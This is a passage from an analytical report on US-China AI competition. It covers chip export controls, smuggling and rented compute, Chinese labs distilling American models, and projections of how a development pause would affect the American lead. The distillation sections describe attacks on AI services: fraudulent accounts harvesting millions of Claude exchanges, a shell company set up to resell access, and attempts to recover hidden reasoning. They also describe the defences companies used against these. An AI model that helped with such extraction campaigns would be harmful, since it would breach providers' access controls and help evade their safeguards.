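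DeepSeek is training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips, according to the *Journal*'s sources. If V5 comes close to the frontier, it will be the best evidence yet that China can do the hardest kind of training without Nvidia. But China would still have too few Ascend chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

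### How China gets foreign chips

80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of them legally, smuggle others and rent the rest.

Legal sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China have started and stopped as American policy has changed. After Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022, the company designed weaker ones for China. Washington restricted those in 2023, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which it sold until April 2025. McGuire recounts in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. A rule in January 2026 replaced blanket refusal with case-by-case review.

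But Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect China's own chip industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to zero. Chinese companies still bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI this year. These cards are made for gaming and design, and fall just below the export limits.

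Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Such estimates depend heavily on what investigators uncover. News of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. When Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

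Renting has been the main way for Chinese companies to get around American limits on chip sales. The rules barred Nvidia from selling them its best chips, but in practice they could rent the same chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. ChinaTalk doubted that labs could use much rented compute for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. The *Wall Street Journal* nevertheless reports that many labs trained models this way in Malaysia and Indonesia.

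King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting could already be adding more than 60% to China's compute. Based on ChinaTalk's medians, the increase would be about 56%.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of a data-centre company, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting access to advanced chips, with a rule that took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

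Linked data centres count as one, and the rule can apply to chips already installed. Operators who already exceed the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence now, unless they are going to companies that are headquartered in the United States and meet reporting requirements.

The US Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside export law. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services. This could help anyone who challenges the rule restricting remote access in court.

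Chinese companies had expected tighter controls. On 12 November Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that they were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington acted (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). A week later Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Bankers began to reconsider financing Nvidia chips that a Singapore company planned to rent to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access".

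Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said the chip rules and American measures against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. But the founder of a company that builds applications on existing models saw little effect on firms like his, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The chip rules therefore threaten China's progress towards stronger models more than its use of existing ones.

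If renting adds 56% to 60% to China's compute, losing all the rented capacity would cut the total by a little over a third. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because Chinese labs are already looking for capacity in America and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties, and they could also rent fewer than 750 chips at each of many unlinked sites. Neither method is likely to give them a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. It is too early to see the effect in benchmark scores.

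### Pauses of months

China could do little about its shortage during a pause of six or 12 months. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that additional chip factories take years to build. Epoch assumes that, even with a factory already running, it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing the AI chip that uses it. Huawei plans to release its next two AI chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, but it would need memory for those too.

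American companies could keep buying chips during a pause in building stronger models. The computing power of new chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the total stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If this continued, American companies would end a 12-month pause with two or three times as many chips as they had at the start. They could then make the delayed progress faster than they could have before the pause.

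During a pause, American companies might buy fewer chips because they could not use them to train better models. They now buy any chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China. If their demand fell, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China, and the US government would have to resist that lobbying.

Dozens of developers share China's existing chips, and Beijing could concentrate them on one or two projects. Other developers and their customers would have fewer chips, but the best Chinese lab could move much faster than the national total suggests. For a short pause, the chip shortage makes an r below 1 likely as long as export controls hold, but chip counts alone are not enough to estimate how far below.

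### Pauses of years

The shortage is a weaker safeguard in a pause of several years, though Epoch's central forecast still puts China far behind in 2028. If Huawei relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, Epoch expects it to make the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips that year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch expects China's memory supply to improve a great deal, reducing Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from about threefold to ninefold over the same period.

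Other forecasters expect faster progress. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures compute by the electricity it uses, assumes that China's share of the world total will rise from about 11% to 15% in 2031. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* is the most optimistic about China and expects the country to stop depending on foreign AI chips in 2027 or 2028. It points out that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew almost 14-fold in just over two years. But many of the chips behind that growth contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so revenue is a poor measure of China's independence.

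| Forecast | Date | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | Huawei makes 1% as much compute as Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, smuggled HBM at ten times Chinese supply | 2028 | 11% as much as Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12–18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028 |
| Europe 2031 | 2031 | 15% of the world's compute |
| Futurum Group | 2027–2028 | Free of dependence on foreign AI chips |

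Epoch's forecast for 2030 can also be used to estimate roughly what would happen if a pause stopped American chip production from growing. If Nvidia produced no more computing power in 2030 than in 2028, it would still produce about seven times as much as Huawei. But if Nvidia's output then stayed flat while Huawei's doubled every year, a hypothetical rate, Huawei's annual output would catch up in less than three years.

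China's progress in chips depends heavily on chipmaking tools. Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and the *Journal* puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. SMIC is expanding with the machines it has and, according to Tom's Hardware, aims to produce 100,000 wafers a month of its most advanced chips within about two years and 500,000 by 2030. It might not reach these targets, and with low yields many of the chips would not work.

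If China solved these problems, its larger electricity supply would become the advantage that Aschenbrenner expected. A pause that delayed superintelligence until 2040, the AI Futures Project's goal, would last well beyond the dates in all these forecasts. The chip shortage might protect an American lead in the first few years of such a pause, but it can't be relied on to do so until the end.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

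Huang has argued that America should keep selling to China so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American technology. On this view, export controls extend America's lead in the short term but shorten it later. The blog AI Central similarly argues that Chinese planners learned from Washington's reversals that they could not rely on American chips. The Chinese government launched its third national semiconductor fund with $47.5 billion in May 2024, and the fund was already paying for an alternative by the time Washington relaxed its rules.

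Huawei has gained customers. It expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that they expect Chinese labs to rely more on domestic chips. As more developers use Huawei's Ascend chips, they will also help the company find and fix faults in its software.

The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, and that Beijing can create still more by restricting imports of American chips. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 even when Washington allowed them, which supports this reply. China also wanted independence before the controls began, and its 2017 national AI plan had already listed hardware as a weakness.

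Both sides could be right about different controls. A ban on selling finished chips to China sends customers to Huawei, but Huawei cannot supply many more of them while other bans keep it short of memory and chipmaking equipment. So over the next year or two, the controls probably reduce China's computing power far more than they increase it. Over a decade, the customers, profits and experience Huawei gains could matter more, especially if China learns to make its own chipmaking equipment. Supporters of a long pause therefore have more reason to care about controls on that equipment than on finished chips.

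People who cite the AI race to oppose slowing down have not always supported export controls. David Sacks said that "every month counts" because America was only six to nine months ahead, but as a White House adviser he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Sacks could reply, like Huang, that dependence on American chips is a form of control, but chips that Chinese labs bought during a pause would help them catch up before it ended.

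### Other states

No third country has enough compute to take the lead soon. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* reports that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database. The European Union, Norway and Japan come next in an Epoch ranking cited in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute in 2031, and that all other countries outside the United States and China will have about 11% combined.

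Most of these countries also depend on American chips, so the US government could restrict supply to any that tried to take the lead during a pause. They matter more as places where Chinese or American companies could continue work that their home governments had stopped.

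## Evidence that Chinese labs copy American models

Chinese labs make up for part of their chip shortage by learning from American models. There is strong evidence that they copy these models, but much weaker evidence of how much copying helps them.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and train their own model, the student, to give similar answers. In the original 2015 version, the student learned to match the probability the teacher gave each possible answer. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough for this, so outsiders train on the text of the answers instead, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, considers training data written by models arguably the most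 useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day.

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which developers give the model a problem with a checkable answer, let it try many times and reward the attempts that succeed. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts must write 1,000 solutions, on average, to get one success to learn from. A teacher model that solves the problem half the time supplies a correct solution after an average of two attempts. The student can also imitate every step of that solution, whereas in simple reinforcement learning it learns only whether the final answer was right. Such training now takes up much of American labs' computing, so a follower that skips even part of it saves a great deal of computing.

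Distillation does not remove all of this work. Reinforcement learning works best on a model's own attempts, and Lambert says that generating these takes most of the computing. Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled answers mainly as a way to get a model started, after which reinforcement learning produces the large gains. In the example above, a student that had learned from the teacher to solve the problem one time in ten would still have to make ten attempts per success, down from 1,000.

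### Other ways of following

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is only one way they do this.

Chinese labs also reuse methods that American labs have published or shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible can help even without instructions. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used a tenth as much computing as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. A source told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by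 now if ChatGPT had not appeared.

Followers can also buy training material later and more cheaply. Frontier labs pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way to grade the results. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely some months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical labs waits a few months and gets the same training for a tenth of the price, leaving it more money to spend elsewhere.

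Researchers spread ideas when they change jobs and when they gossip. Spies might steal research secrets or a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Stealing the weights would give a lab the whole model, while distillation only imitates some of its behaviour.

Some of these routes also help American labs, which can read Chinese papers and study Chinese open-weight models. Researchers also move in both directions. Epoch therefore doubts that the spread of ideas does much to offset a tenfold difference in compute. Distillation is more one-sided, since the weaker model has more to learn from the stronger one.

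### The companies' disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to which the company does not sell access in China. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

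Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests also matched its product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The speed and scale of the switch suggest that MiniMax was deliberately keeping up with the most advanced models, although an ordinary customer might also want the newest one.

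The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, were much larger. The daily averages below follow from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
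| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the number in February. Anthropic may have become better at detecting such campaigns, so the practice may not have grown that much. But in February Lambert had called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and by July DeepSeek was making several times that many every day.

The labs used Claude for more than generating training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work, while saving at least some of them for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help with research on its training systems and model design. Zhipu used it to write practice tasks, judge answers and filter training data. Anthropic also names SenseTime and MiniMax, but gives no totals for them. It says that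 SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access, apparently to collect such records itself.

Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it has not offered to the general public. Labs can only distill models they can access, so withholding a model from sale protects it much better than trying to police customers.

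Other American companies have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to TechInformed. Just Security reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Google published its own evidence at about the same time.

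In April, the White House formally accused Chinese labs of copying American models. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House said the company had trained the model partly on data taken illicitly from American labs and on banned American chips in Thailand. These statements are independent confirmation only if the government had evidence beyond what the American labs gave it.

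Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and some have identified themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, according to an article in Hindustan Times. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the internet now contains a lot of text written by American models, and a Chinese model could pick up their habits from that text without its developer querying those models directly. Similarity in style is also a poor measure of how much skill one model got from another.

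### Interests and replies

The American companies making these accusations compete with the Chinese labs. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, and it used its February disclosure to argue for the export controls it already favoured. Outsiders cannot easily check its counts because they come from its own records. But OpenAI and Google, which also compete with Anthropic, describe the same practice. Anthropic's measures against distillation may also cost it 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times, and it would have little reason to accept that loss if the problem were invented.

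Chinese institutions mostly dispute that distillation is theft, rather than that it happens. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes it as a widely accepted industry technique that American labs have recast as theft and a national security threat. According to AI Under Heaven, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, defended it in August as a legitimate practice that keeps AI development open. Many Chinese researchers see nothing unethical in it, since American labs built their own models on text they took freely from the internet.

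Distillation is common, and American labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They object to competitors using false accounts to copy those models. Whether this is theft matters for law and diplomacy, but it doesn't change how useful a copied skill is to a Chinese lab.

### What experiments show

DeepSeek's own research gives the clearest measure of what distillation can do. It trained small models on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model. One of them rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch compares R1, as the teacher, with four students that DeepSeek built from Alibaba's Qwen models:

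| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the two harder tests. Epoch estimates that distillation saved several times the initial training compute on GPQA and hundreds of times or more on MATH, but it suspects that single tests exaggerate the general benefit. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of their training text, though other improvements could explain part of that. Overall, Epoch thinks distillation may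 increase efficiency several-fold across a broad range of skills.

These experiments differ from what Chinese labs do with Claude. DeepSeek could see all of its own model's reasoning and was teaching much weaker students. A lab that distills Claude sees less of Claude's work, and its own model may already be nearly as good in some fields, which leaves less to gain. Lambert adds that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but it gives no figures.

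The amount of data is not the main obstacle to copying a model. Lambert guesses that each exchange in the February disclosure contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. MiniMax and Moonshot would then have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens together, which he thinks could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1.

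### The Institute for Progress estimate

The best-known attempt to express the benefit in months comes from the Institute for Progress. ChinaTalk sets out its reasoning:

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Going by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
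3. Distillation experiments, including those with R1, suggest that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months.
4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the average of seven that Epoch measured.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the gain to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This fits a simple rule in which every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months:

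lead = 3.25 × log₂(compute advantage).

A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, or 13 months. If distillation makes Chinese compute count for four times as much, the effective advantage falls to fourfold, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

The rule also shows how much the answer depends on the first step. The figures in the last column below are based on an assumed actual lead of 6.5 months, with the rest attributed to copying.

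| Compute advantage | Lead that compute predicts | Months recovered by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 13 | 6.5 |
| 10-fold | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| 7-fold | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| 5-fold | 7.5 | 1.0 |

The two lowest ratios come from counts of all the chips in each country. But a few companies make the best models, and the gap between those companies is wider. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. A ratio of 16 between leading labs is therefore plausible, though Alibaba and ByteDance have much more money than the startups.

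The second step is less certain. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, a year of frontier progress is worth about a 13-fold increase in compute, counting both additional chips and better methods. Better methods are very hard to measure. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. The same compute advantage would imply a lead of about 19 months if a year of progress were worth only a sixfold increase, and just under ten months if it were worth a 30-fold increase.

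The third step generalizes from only a few experiments on small models to the whole Chinese industry. Epoch itself judges the gain in efficiency to be several-fold, which is consistent with a factor of four but too vague to confirm it.

The close match with the measured lead isn't strong confirmation either. ChinaTalk adds two months to that lead, for a total of about nine, to account for models that American labs have not yet released. That would leave only about four months for copying to explain after accounting for compute. Efficient Chinese engineering, or models that do better on benchmarks than in use, could also explain some of those months. ChinaTalk still thinks that fast following as a whole saves Chinese labs slightly more than 6.5 months, because the Institute counted only distillation.

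Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar estimate. According to Hindustan Times, researchers put the current gap at about three to six months, and Khan estimates that it could almost double without distillation. His estimate and the Institute's may rest on much of the same thin evidence, so their agreement adds little support. Distillation seems most likely to save Chinese labs several months, but one month or close to a year would not be very surprising.

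### Those who think it matters less

Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to the later training of Chinese models, and he doubts that anyone can measure its benefit in months. His main reason is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, and Chinese labs have built excellent systems of their own for it. But he also calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for any lab without enough chips. This is close to the Institute's claim, except that the Institute puts a number on the benefit.

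Millidge also says that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it worked. He adds that American labs pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same, and its labs distill because it is cheaper.

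His example shows that Chinese labs could manage without copying American models, but not that they could progress as quickly. Hiring experts and running more attempts take time, money and chips, and chips are what these labs lack most. The September disclosure also weakens the claim that copying affects only the start of training. Millidge lists the variety of practice tasks and the reliability of the marking among the real bottlenecks of reinforcement learning, and Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude for both.

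Both men know distillation from their own work, and Millidge says his company uses it too. Their doubts therefore deserve weight, though both have an interest in keeping the practice respectable. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions against the Chinese labs, concede that the size of the effect is unclear and disputed. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before restricting AI models.

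### Chinese invention and the ByteDance test

Chinese labs have clearly done more than copy. DeepSeek invented Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. AI Under Heaven argues that China leads the world in research that makes models more efficient. ChinaTalk replies that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, and that American labs can adopt the Chinese ones too. Epoch sees no reason to expect labs with less compute to invent faster, because testing new ideas takes compute.

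Much of this inventiveness goes into products that resemble American ones. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents usually appear four to six months after an American lab releases something new. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality. Wildeford and Bearman think copying makes Chinese labs look more independent than they are. They compare this impression to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials wrongly believed the Soviet Union had pulled ahead.

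In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI staff not to distill other companies' models, according to accounts in the Chinese and American press. In the Chinese outlet LatePost's paraphrase, he reasoned that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead. *The Information* reported instead that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang acknowledged that doing without distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. The company had barred its staff from distilling closed models since 2023, so the 2026 ban was less of a change than it sounded.

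Zhang's admission supports the view that distillation matters, since ByteDance would lose little by giving it up if it didn't help much. But he might have been excusing other weaknesses, and ByteDance differs from its rivals in too many other ways for a comparison with them to isolate the effect of distillation. Unlike most Chinese AI startups, it also earns enough from its other businesses to get by with weaker models for a while.

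A lab that copies another lab's model may eventually surpass it. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. But Anthropic had full access to Opus and enough compute to improve Sonnet further. A Chinese lab might pass an American model in the same way, though it would need good training methods of its own.

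### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

American labs have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning. Both companies try to detect and block suspicious requests. Anthropic checks the identity of users whose accounts show signs of abuse, and has limited how new accounts can alter the earlier parts of a conversation. It also charges for requests that Claude refuses as distillation attempts.

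Anthropic says early evidence shows its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. These are the companies' own figures. Anthropic can't count campaigns it fails to notice, and it expects distillers to adapt. In ChinaTalk's view, the protection works better for mathematics than for coding, which is more important for AI research.

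Even the claimed reduction would leave many exchanges. A 90% cut from 190 million leaves 19 million, more than in the whole February disclosure. A 99% cut leaves 1.9 million, over twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, though each would probably be less useful for training without full reasoning. The effect on Chinese models will take time to appear, because a training run can last three months and the labs still have everything they collected earlier.

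### Level and speed

Copying American models can give a Chinese lab a one-time gain or speed up its ongoing progress. Suppose one lab gained six months by copying in the past and now makes a full year's progress each year by its own work. Another makes six months' progress a year by its own work and gains another six from each year's American releases. As long as American labs keep releasing models, both labs may stay seven months behind, and benchmarks can't be used to tell them apart. If the releases stopped, the first lab would continue at full speed (r = 1), while the second would slow to half speed (r = 0.5) once it had absorbed what was already available.

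The Institute's estimate concerns how advanced Chinese models are at a given time. Under the rule above, a fourfold gain in effective compute moves China 6.5 months forward but does not change its long-run speed. China keeps that gain only if its labs distill each new generation of American models. If they lost access to those models while American labs kept advancing, the lag would grow from 6.5 to 13 months and then stop growing. If that took a year, China would advance by only 5.5 months during it, so a one-time loss would look like slower progress until the lag stopped growing.

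Copying could also keep speeding up Chinese AI development after the copying stops. A lab that has distilled strong coding skills from an American model can use its own model to write training software, run experiments and prepare data. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped to train itself, according to CNAS (2026).

MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model and the regular delay before Chinese equivalents appear suggest that these labs depend on new American releases. DeepSeek's success with reinforcement learning alone shows that they could also make progress without them. Copying therefore probably makes Chinese models both more capable and faster to improve, though nobody has measured how much it contributes to each. If the countermeasures hold, they may make this possible to measure. China's lag should grow for a time and then settle if copying mainly raises the level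 of its models, but should keep growing as long as American labs advance if its rate of progress depends on copying.

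## Projections of what a pause would do to the lead

### If American models stood still

The best Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If that is the gap when American companies stop building stronger models, and Chinese labs then advance as fast as American labs did before the pause, China would catch up after seven months and be five months ahead after a year. This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American models. According to ChinaTalk, it is a common intuition that China would continue at much the same rate and eventually take the lead.

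The result changes if China's position depends partly on copying. Estimates based on chips suggest that Chinese labs would be about 13 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. During a freeze they could still learn from the American models already on sale, so they would draw level at about month 7 as before. But copying couldn't take them past the frozen American level. At month 7 their own work would still be six months behind that level, so China wouldn't pass it until month 13.

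Copying American models might instead speed up Chinese progress, in which case Chinese labs would slow down once new American models stopped appearing. If they slowed to half speed, China would catch up at month 14 and immediately move ahead. The table shows America's lead in months at the end of pauses of different lengths, with negative numbers indicating a Chinese lead.

| | 3-month pause | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 18-month pause |
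|---|---|---|---|---|
| China does not depend on American models | 4 | 1 | −5 | −11 |
| Copying adds a fixed six months | 4 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| China slows to half speed | 5.5 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

A fixed gain from copying does not protect the lead during a six-month pause, because China still has plenty of American work to absorb. It helps only between months 7 and 13, when it keeps the two countries level. If the gain is fixed, then, a pause of about a year could be acceptable to someone who wants only to avoid being overtaken, but not to someone who wants to keep a margin.

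Real labs would not stay at the American level for six months. A lab that had copied a strong model could use it in its own research and overtake the American labs sooner. But copying probably yields less as the copying model approaches the ability of the original, so China might catch up later than month 7.

### What would move the dates

The first two rows of the table assume that Chinese labs can match America's recent pace, which has been unusually fast. The research organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If American labs had made their last seven months of progress at double the historical rate, Chinese labs moving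 at the historical rate would need 14 months to match it. That is probably too long, since METR was describing one company's current speed. In July, scaling01 projected that China would need about nine to 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

China would catch up sooner if it had more chips. The Institute for Progress uses a rule that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. By that rule, a China with twice as many chips would catch up at about month 4, once it had trained a model on them. But its chip supply is now shrinking. The Institute estimates that rented foreign chips make up nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Losing both would set China back almost three months by the same rule, so it would catch up at about month 10.

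Some labs could lose much more. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said its major releases might go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign computing. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would improve at half its current pace or less. Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the release may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The large companies are better protected. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and that Beijing could let in the many H200s reportedly in Hong Kong.

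If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, China would catch up as soon as its engineers got the model running. A stolen model would also be more valuable during a pause, because no newer American model would overtake it. Stolen research methods would take longer to help. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that instantly knew how to reproduce an innovation would need a new training run, which might take three months.

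Self-improvement could shorten the period in which the two countries are level. METR's figures imply that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If Chinese labs got the same help once they had equally good models at month 7, they would finish the remaining six months of work in three and a half months. They would then take the lead at month 10 or 11 instead of month 13. They would probably get less help than Anthropic, because they have fewer chips for running AI researchers.

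Work that America continued during the pause would reduce the ground it lost. ChinaTalk estimates that American labs may already have unreleased models about two months ahead of their public ones, in which case China would not draw level until month 9. The labs could also end a 12-month pause with two or three times as many chips. By the Institute's rule, the extra chips would be worth three to five months of progress, so once the labs had trained a new model, the pause would have set them back seven to nine months instead of 12.

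### Limits on inputs and delays to releases

In December 2026, ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down without stopping. It concluded that America could do this and keep its lead more easily than many people think, which strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for an agreement with China. ChinaTalk considered two policies. The government could restrict the inputs to AI development, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research, or it could let the labs keep building but make them hold new models back longer for safety testing.

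ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to erase a good part of America's lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. China also has too few chips to take full advantage.

The Institute's rule gives a rough estimate of the loss. After allowing for copying, it puts America's compute advantage at fourfold and its lead at 6.5 months. If American labs gave up half their compute, the lead would fall to 3.25 months, and if they gave up three-quarters, it would disappear. These figures may be too pessimistic, because slower American progress would also leave less to copy. But the rule extrapolates from past growth, when AI did much less of the research, and it can't be used to estimate how much a limit on automated research would reduce the lead.

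Delays to releases work differently, because US labs keep improving their internal models, which Chinese labs can't query. In ChinaTalk's example, releases are delayed by an extra six months, and copying is worth about six months of progress to China. Chinese labs would then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries' models might hardly change.

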